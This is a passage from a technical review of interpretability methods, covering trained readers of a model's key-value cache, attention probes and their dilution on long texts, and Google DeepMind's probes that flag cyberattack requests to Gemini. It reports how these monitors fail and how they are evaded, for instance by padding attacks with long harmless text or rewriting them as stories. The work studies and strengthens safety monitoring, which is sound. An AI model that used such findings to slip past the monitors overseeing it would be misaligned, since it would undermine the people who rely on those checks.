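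A second version of the task uses code, with assignments such as "a = 14" followed by a line that swaps two variables. On 300 new examples, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.152, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.112 to 0.142, and the trained readers scored 0.610 to 0.688. When the readers could attend only to a comment line placed after the swap, they scored 0.055, even though the comment's tokens had been able to attend to everything before them, including the swap line. The readers therefore depend on the swap line and can't use just any later text. However, they had been trained to read the swap line, so a reader trained on the comment line might do better.

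### Routing and payload

The operation line's cached states could help a reader in two ways. They could determine which visible line the reader takes a value from, which Wu and Shomali call routing. Or they could supply the value itself, the payload. Take a recipient prompt with these lines:

a = 14

b = 18

c = 20

d = 11

a = b + 1

The new value of a is 19. A donor with the same four assignments but the operation a = c + 1 gives 21. After Wu and Shomali copied the donor's keys and values for the operation line into the recipient, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 21 in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the transplant. The model could have taken the number from the transplanted states, or those states could have directed it to the line "c = 20". When Wu and Shomali hid that line, the model never answered 21, so the transplanted states had directed it there. The untrained model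 already does this routing, and all the trained readers did it more strongly except one, which matched the untrained model.

The test for the payload sets c to 22 in the recipient and uses a donor that differs only in having b = 22. The recipient's answer is still 19, and the donor's is 23. With all four assignments hidden, the reader can attend only to "a = b + 1", so 23 can come only from the transplanted states. The three trained readers answered 23 in 46.7% to 50.8% of cases, and the untrained model in 11.7%. Without a transplant, the trained readers gave that answer in at most 5.0% of cases. The gap between what is stored and what the model retrieves is smaller in Mistral-7B, where the untrained model scored 19.2% and the trained readers 30.0% to 32.5%.

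The untrained model failed most clearly when only the line that gives b was missing. Its accuracy in the recipient fell from 0.933 to zero, even though trained readers can often recover b's value from the cached operation line.

When all the lines are visible, the trained readers seem to search the text for a line that contains the value stored at "b", even if that line belongs to another variable. After the same transplant, with b = 18 and c = 22 in the text, they answered 23 in 30.0% to 50.8% of cases. Hiding the c line made this answer less common, and hiding the b line made it more common. When no visible line contained 22, they answered 23 in only 10.0% to 19.2% of cases. This behaviour was much weaker in Mistral-7B.

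The untrained Llama model relies more on names and positions. In a separate test, Wu and Shomali took the variable that the donor's operation reads and split its properties across different lines of the recipient. The answer followed a line that shared only the variable's name in 41% of cases, one that shared only its position in 32%, and one that shared only its value in 13%.

### One token in the middle layers

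The stored value sits at a single token, the "b" in "a = b + 1". Copying only that token's keys and values made the model give the donor's answer as often as copying the whole operation line did, and copying the other tokens had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most of the effect came from layers 12 to 15 and a smaller part from layers 8 to 11. In Mistral-7B, the effect came from layers 14 to 17.

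The untrained model keeps its routing information at the same token. Wu and Shomali overwrote that token's states in layers 12 to 15 with states from a prompt in which the variable was never assigned a value. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.24, and in about half of the cases it instead added one to the old value of a. Training therefore seems to have let the reader answer from information that the model already writes for another purpose, rather than creating a new store.

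The token holds the value of b, not the result of the addition. With the donor's "b" token in place, the trained readers often gave 22 when asked for b and 23 when asked for a, so they must have added one after the question arrived. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't compute the updated state as they read. The cache can hold the information needed for an update that the model has not yet carried out. The boxes result may have the same explanation, but Wu and Shomali located the stored value only in the addition task.

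What the reader can recover also seems to depend on which variables the operation mentions. For a = b + 1, training made a and b recoverable from the operation line, while c and d stayed at chance. Wu and Shomali chose this comparison of mentioned and unmentioned variables after their original measure showed no effect. That measure failed to show one because it required the answers for a, b and an unmentioned variable to follow the donor together. The result is plausible and appeared in two readers, but it would be more convincing if a new test confirmed it.

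### How far the trained access extends

The gap between stored and retrieved information also appears in less artificial texts. Wu and Shomali used ToMi, a set of short stories about people moving objects, and asked where an object had been at the start, with only the line about its move visible. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.040, and the trained readers scored at least 0.970. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, readers based on the 1B model had to give the final number from a worked solution without the question or the last line. They scored 0.205 to 0.233, and the untrained reader scored 0.023. These two tests show that the answers can be recovered, but not that the mechanism is the same as in the code task.

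The gap disappears on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With the question hidden and the answer options visible, Llama-3.1-8B without reader training scored 0.599, close to its 0.638 with everything visible. The score fell to 0.299 when the writer had read a question from a different subject. The model had evidently stored information about the question in the cache entries for the answer options and could retrieve it without training. This may be because the model already judges the options as it reads them.

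Trained readers generalize poorly to answers and operations outside their training. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 25 scored at most 0.168 on numbers from 30 to 45. They did well when only the other numbers in the prompt were outside the training range, so the difficulty lay in producing unfamiliar answers. Training on numbers from 10 to 99 raised the scores on 30–45 to between 0.360 and 0.470, but scores on 200–299 remained near zero. A reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" in all 256 tests of a fourth. A low score therefore doesn't show that the cache lacks the information, since the reader may not have learned to express it.

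The readers also become worse at ordinary reading, where nothing is hidden. Their accuracy fell by 0.017 to 0.168 on the code swap, and from 0.970 to between 0.460 and 0.885 on GSM8K. This matters little if a reader is used only for inspection, but it is a drawback if the adapter is meant to improve the model for general use.

It is less clear whether the adapter looks up a stored value or works it out from clues. The reader is a whole language model with a correction at every layer, so it can do a lot of computation. Training only the query and key matrices worked about as well as training the value and output matrices as well, which might suggest that the adapter mainly redirects attention. But training only the value and output matrices also worked in one of two cases, and Wu and Shomali conclude that the comparison doesn't settle the matter. They also didn't vary the adapter's rank or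 compare it with a control of equal capacity. The single-token transplants show that the answer depends on information stored at "b", but not how directly that information encodes the number.

All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger two ran at 4-bit precision. Wu and Shomali would train a reader for another model family only if it did the addition task reasonably well, since a model that can't do the task may store nothing useful. Of the five families they tried, only Mistral-7B qualified. Larger models pass such tests easily, but nobody has shown that they store values the same way.

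### Pooling the cache into one vector

In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the cache as a ready-made summary of a text. Many methods for judging a model's answers use hidden states, which a serving system normally discards, whereas the cache is already in memory, so reading it requires almost no extra storage.

The cache first has to be reduced to a manageable size. Llama-3.1-8B caches 65,536 numbers per token. For text classification, Xing and colleagues joined each key to its value, averaged the results over all tokens, heads and layers, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. This leaves 256 numbers for a whole text. They compared this vector with those from Gemini-Embedding-001, a model trained specifically to turn texts into vectors, and with random vectors.

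| Classification dataset | Pooled cache | Gemini embedding | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon counterfactuals | 0.353 | 0.882 | 0.522 |
| DBpedia | 0.594 | 0.948 | 0.072 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 0.625 | 0.886 | 0.327 |
| Tweet topics | 0.371 | 0.711 | 0.159 |

The pooled cache clearly contains some information about topic and tone, but it scores far below the dedicated embedding on every dataset and below random vectors on the Amazon data. Averaging probably causes much of the loss, because the fifth coordinate of one head's value has no particular relation to the fifth coordinate of another's, and keys at different positions have been rotated differently. Xing and colleagues also report scores for hidden states with the same pooling, which match the cache's scores to four decimal places on all four datasets. Two different representations are very unlikely to match that closely,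 so the comparison looks like a mistake and can't show which is better.

Xing and colleagues had better results when they asked whether a model's own answer was correct. Here they averaged the value vectors over layers but kept the tokens and heads separate, which gives one vector eₜ for each token t. They then measured how far the vector moves from one token to the next, and by what angle it turns:

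Δrₜ = ‖eₜ₊₁ − eₜ‖

Δθₜ = the angle between eₜ and eₜ₊₁

One version of their score is √(r² + θ²), where r and θ are the averages of these two quantities over the answer. Another adds r and θ with fixed weights. Neither needs a trained classifier. On Qwen2-7B, the better version had an AUROC of 0.841 on the MATH benchmark and 0.889 on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.644 and 0.749.

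An earlier method based on hidden states scored 0.767 and 0.667 on Qwen2-7B. That method tracks changes across layers, while Xing and colleagues track changes across tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the cache. When they tracked the cache across layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the score on TheoremQA fell to about chance.

A simpler baseline, which scores answers by the model's highest token probabilities, also gave odd results. For Qwen2-7B, its AUROC was 0.124 on MATH and 0.049 on TheoremQA, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the score would give 0.876 and 0.951, higher than the cache-based score on both tasks. Either the more confident answers were usually wrong or the sign of the score was flipped by mistake. In both cases, a user with some labelled examples could find the right direction and would then do better with token probabilities than with the cache.

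Xing and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate a question's difficulty from pooled keys and values, and used the estimate to decide whether the model should write out its reasoning. They got their best result with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 500 MATH problems.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason at length | 0.536 | 540 |
| Switch using the cache | 0.566 | 657 |
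| Always reason at length | 0.590 | 1,839 |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the same kind of switching was slightly less accurate and used more tokens than never reasoning at length. The cache contains usable information about difficulty, but Xing and colleagues report the best of several settings for each test, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

### Keys and values as projections of the residual stream

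The keys and values at each layer are projections of x̄, the token's residual stream vector after normalisation, so a reader of the cache cannot get any information that is not already in the residual stream.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, recomputed keys and values from the residual stream in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. These matched the cached ones exactly, except for the keys in Gemma 3's sliding-window layers, where rotation depends on the position within the window.

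The reverse doesn't generally hold. Suppose x̄ has three coordinates and the projections keep only the first two. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −2) leave identical cache entries, so a property stored in the third coordinate can't be recovered from that layer's cache. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a token's keys and values have 2,048 numbers in total, while the residual stream has 2,560. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the figures are 256 and 896. Of the six models, only Qwen3-0.6B has more numbers in its keys and values combined than in its residual stream. Normalisation also removes the vector's original length.

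For a linear probe, the consequence is exact. A probe with direction w on a cached value v = x̄ W_V computes

v · w = x̄ · (w W_Vᵀ)

which is just a linear probe on the normalised residual stream. With enough training data, the best probe on the values at one layer therefore can't beat the best probe on x̄ at the same layer and token. It may do better with little data, because it has fewer numbers to fit. Success also shows something extra, namely that the property survived the projection and was available for later tokens to copy.

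The value that Wu and Shomali found at "b" must also be present in the residual stream at that token. Their trained reader is more powerful than a linear probe, though, so a linear probe might fail to find the value there.

Qasim and colleagues also propose storing one residual vector per token and recomputing the cache when needed, which would take 5 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3 4B instead of 136. But their formulas need the residual vector at each layer, and storing it at all 34 layers would take 170 kilobytes. Storing it at only one layer means rerunning the later layers to get their vectors, and this can't recover the vectors at earlier layers. For inspection, storing the full residual stream therefore saves no memory over the cache, which a serving system already keeps.

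Caches also need protection, because someone who obtains an unencrypted cache can reconstruct the prompt (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*).

### Models without a full cache

Some current models, including the large Qwen3.5 models, replace attention in many layers with a recurrent state of fixed size. In the layers described by *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), each head keeps one matrix and a short window of the latest inputs, and updates both at every token. Fu and colleagues explain that one number in such a state can combine contributions from many tokens. The state therefore has no separate row for "b", or for any other token, that a researcher could read, block or replace. A researcher can still copy the whole state from one text to another or train a probe on it.

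These hybrid models keep an ordinary cache in their remaining attention layers, but it holds only part of the information they use to answer. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) processed a prompt with Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before the model answered. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at exact retrieval with only the attention cache, and none with only the recurrent state. They replied in the right language in 70% to 80% of cases with only the recurrent state, and in 1% with only the attention cache. When the researchers combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer contained the value from the first text and was in the language of the second. A reader trained only on the attention cache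 of such a model could therefore recover a number from the prompt but miss an instruction about how to reply.

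## Attention probes

An attention probe is a single trained layer that turns a text's activations into a label. It is much smaller than Wu and Shomali's trained readers, which were whole language models with an adapter. The probe's main task is to combine the activations, because a language model produces one per token and a classifier must output one score per text.

Many probes avoid the problem by reading a single token, usually the last one, since the mask lets it attend to everything before it. But the model may not have gathered the relevant information at that token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that each activation contains information about earlier tokens, but in a compressed and filtered form, so combining positions can recover a signal that no single position keeps.

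### Fixed rules for combining tokens

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. In each fixed method, the probe has one direction w and scores each token j as w · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's activation. Suppose a text has four tokens, the second is an insult, and their scores are −1, 5, −1 and −1.

| Rule | Calculation | Output |
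|---|---|---|
| Last token | the final number | −1 |
| Mean | average of all the numbers | 0.5 |
| Maximum | the highest number | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over neighbouring tokens (here two) | 2 |
| Softmax | average weighted by exp(w · xⱼ / φ), here with φ = 5 | 2.15 |

Taking the mean across tokens suits properties that show throughout a text, and taking the maximum suits properties that depend on a few words. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. They used synthetic conversations for training and six other datasets for testing. The probe that used only the last token did consistently badly. The maximum probe did relatively well on medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words indicated the stakes.

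The ranking changes with the task. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that fitting a direction to averaged activations, then taking its maximum score over the text, did no better than using the last token in any of 18 comparisons.

### A trained query

An attention probe learns the weights as well as the direction. With one head, it computes

attention score: sⱼ = q · xⱼ + m j

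weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

output: f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ)

where q is the query, v is the value vector, and m sets a position bias that favours later tokens if it is positive and earlier ones if it is negative. Training adjusts all three. Adding an offset and applying σ turns f into a probability.

A probe with several heads has a separate q, v and m for each, and adds up their outputs:

f = Σₕ Σⱼ aʰⱼ (vʰ · xⱼ)

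An attention probe resembles the attention inside a model, but each head's query q is the same for every text. The head therefore computes one score per token instead of one per pair of tokens. It has no key matrix, because any such matrix could be folded into q.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, traces the use of attention probes on language models to a 2025 study of SAE probes by Kantamneni and colleagues, where they had a minor role. That study and McKenzie and colleagues both used one head and no position bias. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* (Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) added the bias and more heads. Pooling with a single query was already familiar in computer vision, as *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) recounts.

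Several of the fixed rules are special cases of the formula:

- If q and m are zero, every score is zero, every weight is 1/n for a text of n tokens, and the output is the mean.
- If q is zero and m is large, the last token gets nearly all the weight. For three tokens and m = 5, its weight is 0.993. As m grows without limit, the output becomes that of a last-token probe.
- If m is zero and q equals v/φ, the probe is the softmax rule from the table. As φ approaches zero, that rule approaches the maximum.

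EleutherAI starts training with q at zero and v at random values. *ReLope* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model that reads images and text will answer correctly. The paper starts q near zero so that the probe begins close to mean pooling and learns from the labels which tokens to emphasise.

The probe in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) pools over layers as well as tokens, so researchers don't have to pick a layer beforehand. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its probe from three random starting points and averages the scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

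### Updating the output token by token

A monitor that runs while a model writes needs a new output after every token. The softmax seems to require going back over the whole text each time, because a new token changes all the weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that this isn't necessary. For each head, the program keeps the current output A and the sum Z = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). When a token arrives with attention score s and value u = v · x, it computes

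Z′ = Z + exp(s)

β = exp(s) / Z′

A′ = A + β (u − A)

Here β is the weight the new token would get in a softmax over all the tokens so far, and every earlier weight is multiplied by 1 − β. Suppose the tokens of "Two old dogs" have scores of 0, 2 and 1 and values of −1, 3 and 1. After "Two", Z is 1 and A is −1. At "old", Z becomes 8.389 and β is 0.881, so A rises to 2.523. At "dogs", Z becomes 11.107 and β is 0.245, so A falls to 2.150. Applying the softmax to all three tokens at once gives the same result.

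The program can then discard the token's activation. It stores only two numbers per head, however long the text, and the total computation grows in proportion to the text's length. In practice, it stores the logarithm of Z because Z itself can become too large for the computer to represent.

This works because the probe's query is fixed, whereas the model's own attention uses a new one at every token. The position bias isn't a problem, because counting positions from the end of the text instead of the beginning would change all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

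McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a single-head probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 operations per token, while running the same model again with a classification prompt takes about 140 billion. They assume that the model is already processing the text for a user, so the probe's figure excludes the operations needed to compute the activations.

### EleutherAI's tests

EleutherAI tested attention probes on activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Some of the datasets came from the code of an earlier project, MOSAIC, and included jailbreak prompts, banking queries, news articles, product reviews and short biographies. The rest came from *Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, from which EleutherAI used only datasets with a single label per text.

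Each probe was trained on 80% of a dataset and scored on the rest. The attention probes were trained for 500 steps with AdamW, the usual gradient method for neural networks. The mean and last-token probes were trained for 2,000 steps with L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss and suits small problems such as fitting a linear classifier.

On the MOSAIC datasets, mean probes generally did better than last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads did better than mean probes on most datasets, but single-head probes had mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight.

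The optimiser affects such comparisons. Mean probes did better with L-BFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head probe beat every mean probe trained with AdamW, but only most of those trained with L-BFGS. Training all probes the same way can therefore make an attention probe look better than it is.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes on 12 public datasets with Gemma-2 9B. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975 and their linear probe only 0.814, but a logistic regression from earlier work scored 0.944 on the same data. They attribute their linear probe's low score to training settings chosen for much larger probes. Those settings produced most of the attention probe's apparent advantage.

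On the second group of datasets, last-token probes generally did better than mean probes. Even a single-head attention probe beat the mean probe, but eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, and the results were noisy. A single head with a large position bias can reproduce a last-token probe exactly, so when an attention probe does worse, training must have either failed to find those settings or found others that fit the training examples better but new texts worse.

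EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as the better of the two simpler probes on a given dataset. They are still useful to someone who doesn't know which simpler probe to choose.

Other researchers have had less success with attention probes. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that mean pooling worked poorly on short stories, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens, but that softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a single-head attention probe did consistently worse than a matched linear probe with mean pooling. Balancing the two classes in the training data helped a lot but didn't close the gap. That experiment represented each activation by its angles to 600 reference activations, so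 the result may not apply to probes on raw activations.

McKenzie and colleagues found only small differences among their best probes. The attention probe came first on the development data, with a mean AUROC above 0.95, while the softmax rule scored slightly higher on the test data. The mean rule did best when there were few training examples. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that attention probes performed well above chance on reasoning traces.

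### What the probe's weights show

A trained probe gives every token a weight, which people can plot over the text. EleutherAI plotted these weights for its single-head probes and found the patterns sometimes illuminating. On biographies from a dataset built to study gender bias, the probe attends to gender-related words, which is useful to know when checking a classifier for shortcuts.

EleutherAI also measured how widely the attention weights spread by dividing their entropy by the entropy of equal weights on a text of the same length. A ratio near 1 means the head weights all tokens almost equally, and a ratio near 0 means it relies on very few tokens. The ratio varied a lot between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads, so a plot of one head from an eight-head probe is likely to be less sharp than a plot of a single-head probe.

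As in a model's own attention heads, a token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so McKenzie and colleagues plot both for each word. In a text about money laundering, "money" and "launder" have high values and high weights, so the probe classifies the text as high-stakes. In another text, "jammer" has a high value, but the largest weights are on "research" and "purposes", and the probe wrongly classifies the text as low-stakes. The weights alone would show only that the probe attended to two harmless words, not that "jammer" had a high value.

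An attention probe's weights depend on the labels the researcher chose, so they are not the model's own attention. Training a second probe for a different label on the same activations would give a different map of the same text. As with the model's own attention maps, the highlighted word may not be where the information came from.

### Dilution on long texts

The softmax can give an important token very little weight in a long text. Suppose one token has an attention score of 5 and a value of 10, and every other token has a score of 0 and a value of −1. The important token gets a weight of 148.4 / (148.4 + 99) = 0.60 in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.015 in a text of 10,000 tokens.

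| Rule | Output for 100 tokens | Output for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 5.60 | −0.84 |
| Best attention-weighted window of ten tokens | 9.37 | 9.37 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

The attention probe's output turns negative at about 1,500 tokens, although the important token hasn't changed. To keep half the attention weight, that token would need a score of 9.2 among 10,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million. Training on short texts does little to push scores that high. Adding heads doesn't help by itself, because each head's softmax has the same problem.

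In a milder case from McKenzie and colleagues' tests, asking for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before requesting instructions on harassing people can lower the probe's score.

*LongGuard* (2026) examines six models that judge whether a text is safe, and measures the share of attention that the token deciding the answer gives to an unsafe passage. As harmless text around the passage grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, that share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. The share rose when the added text repeated the unsafe passage, so the fall was caused by competition from harmless tokens, not by length itself.

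### The Gemini probes

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, using activations from a middle layer. A small two-layer network first transforms each activation xⱼ into yⱼ, which replaces xⱼ in the attention formula. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data.

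Kramár and colleagues' long test prompts combine a request with the code of several software projects. The harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks, compared with 9.98% of the short ones, and raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts. These results fit dilution rather than overtriggering (raising false alarms), which is how Kramár and colleagues describe the probe's problem.

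They tried two replacements for the softmax. MultiMax takes the highest value for each head and adds these up:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vʰ · yⱼ)

The other design keeps the attention weights but applies them only within windows of ten neighbouring tokens. For the window that ends at token t, it computes

f(t) = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with j from t − 9 to t

and then takes the highest f(t) in the text. Dividing by the weights in the window removes the influence of everything outside it. A monitor can still update this output token by token if it remembers the last ten scores and values.

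| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
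| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The combined error covers nine kinds of test, including conversations with several turns and attempts to disguise a request. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The plain attention probe can therefore miss most long attacks and still have a lower combined error than MultiMax.

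MultiMax solves dilution, but its false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. Adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it, so each extra harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, about 1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm, as would nearly all those with 900,000. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82.14% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single stray token less likely to decide the result.

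Training a probe with the softmax and switching to the maximum only at test time also worked badly. When Kramár and colleagues tried this, the probe caught all the long attacks but raised false alarms on 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

The original attention probe could also handle long prompts when trained on them. But the activations for such prompts don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and loading them in pieces made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe came close to the same combined error when trained only on short examples.

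AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. An automated search with it tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at designs based on a maximum. The best had a combined error of 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues describe it as trained only on short prompts. That is true of the probe itself, but the search used some long prompts to choose between designs. The difference between this probe and the rolling-window probe wasn't statistically significant, but both were significantly better than the plain attention probe.

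### Cost compared with a prompted model

The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each prompt. One version of the probe has a combined error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' claim that it outperforms all the language models they tried. The probes did beat the smaller Flash Lite, which had an error of 3.71%.

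A probe can be combined with a prompted model in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. A cascade could also match Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Google DeepMind has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

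These probes are still easy to get around. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of them, while Flash missed 20.65%. The tests cover only requests for cyberattacks, and they examine only the user's prompt, not the model's reply.

On the 12 public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did slightly better than the versions with a maximum. The softmax is therefore a reasonable default when the texts to be classified are about as long as the training texts, but a poor one when they may be much longer.

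### Reading a draft module's cache

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) independently tested MultiMax on the Qwen3.5 models in *Speculative Probing*. In one test, they inserted a passage of personal information into half of a set of documents and cut every document to 2,048 tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small neural network that read the average activation correctly classified 72 of 100 new documents, while MultiMax correctly classified all 100. The two probes read different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

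After being trained to recognise unsafe prompts in one collection, MultiMax scored 80.5% on new prompts from that collection but only 69.0% on prompts from another.

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses a trained vector to query a cache that the system already keeps. Many recent models come with a small extra layer that predicts the next few tokens, so that the main model only has to check them. This layer has its own keys and values for the whole text. Zhang and colleagues replace the next token's embedding in the layer's input with the trained vector. The layer combines this vector with the main model's last hidden state to form a query, then attends to its cached keys and values as usual. A linear classifier takes the result as input. Unlike an attention probe's query, this one depends on the text.

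Only the added vector and the classifier need training, about 8,200 parameters in Qwen3.5-9B compared with 412,000 for MultiMax. The method also classified all 100 documents correctly. It scored 91.3% on Qwen3.5-27B at detecting user requests that contradict the system prompt, against 93.5% for MultiMax and 81.7% for a small network on the last token. A version with two trained vectors did better than MultiMax on the second collection of unsafe prompts, scoring 79.0%. The method still needs thousands of labelled examples per task and a model with a good draft layer. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose draft layer was trained on far less data, it did worse than the last-token network at telling whether a reasoning trace explored several hypotheses.

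## Testing whether a readout reflects what the model uses

An attention probe can label texts correctly, and a description of a head can fit every example a researcher has checked, even if neither shows how the model reaches its answers. Researchers therefore test whether the information can be decoded from the activations, whether the model uses it, whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, and whether the tool helps an investigator discover something. Each of these four tests is more demanding than the last, but a tool can pass a later one and fail an earlier one, because an investigator may benefit from a readout that gets many details wrong.

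### Is the information decodable?

A probe that scores well on new texts has found something in the activations that correlates with the label. But a powerful probe may score well by identifying each word from its activation and memorising that word's usual label. Its score then shows little more than that the activations identify words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task keeps the texts and the set of labels, but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then define

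selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the following invented example, the real task is to tell nouns from other words, and a coin flip decides each word's control label.

| Text | Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light faded | light | noun | other |
| A light bag | light | other | other |
| The dog slept | dog | noun | noun |
| The cat slept | cat | noun | other |

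Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on the real task and 62% on the control task, while a small neural network scores 94% and 90%. The network's selectivity is only 4 points, compared with 28 for the linear probe. Because the network does almost as well on the control task's meaningless labels, its 94% is weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's 90%.

Hewitt and Liang found much the same pattern when they probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for 45 parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to stop networks from memorising, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

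*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but the measure has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than for ranking layers or models.

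The method also needs adapting for attention probes, which label whole texts. Giving each text its own random label would measure how well a probe memorises its training set, but no probe could predict the labels of new texts. A closer equivalent would be to choose an arbitrary property that the probe's query could learn to find, such as the opening word, and assign a random label to each value of that property.

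Even a selective probe may rely on superficial clues. One check is to train a classifier on features of the text alone, such as its length and word counts. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model worked out anything beyond those clues. Another check is to test the probe on data from a different source, where the clues are likely to differ. The hidden-state classifier in the Lookback Lens experiments failed this check when it was trained on questions and tested on summaries.

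Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a case where each label came from a single dataset. They took 250 questions from each of three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation of some observations). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy. After they used regression to remove whatever they could predict from the dataset's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

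They conclude that the probe had detected only the format. But each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing everything correlated with the dataset's name also removes everything correlated with the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds perfectly. Another of their checks looks wrong. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options, but one dataset has two options and the others have four, so it should reach 66.7%.

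The experiment does show that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues also pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, but 5 of 20 random directions had at least as much effect as the intended direction (p = 0.286). A better test would use several datasets for each kind of reasoning and hold some out for testing.

A probe can also decode a property that the model doesn't need. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks. Every input contained three numbers, but each task depended on only two of them. Linear probes recovered the values the current task required. Nonlinear probes also recovered the value it didn't require, although a causal analysis indicated that the model used only the required ones.

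### Does the model use it?

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change it in the activations and see whether the output changes. In a removal test, they delete the part of an activation x that lies along the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

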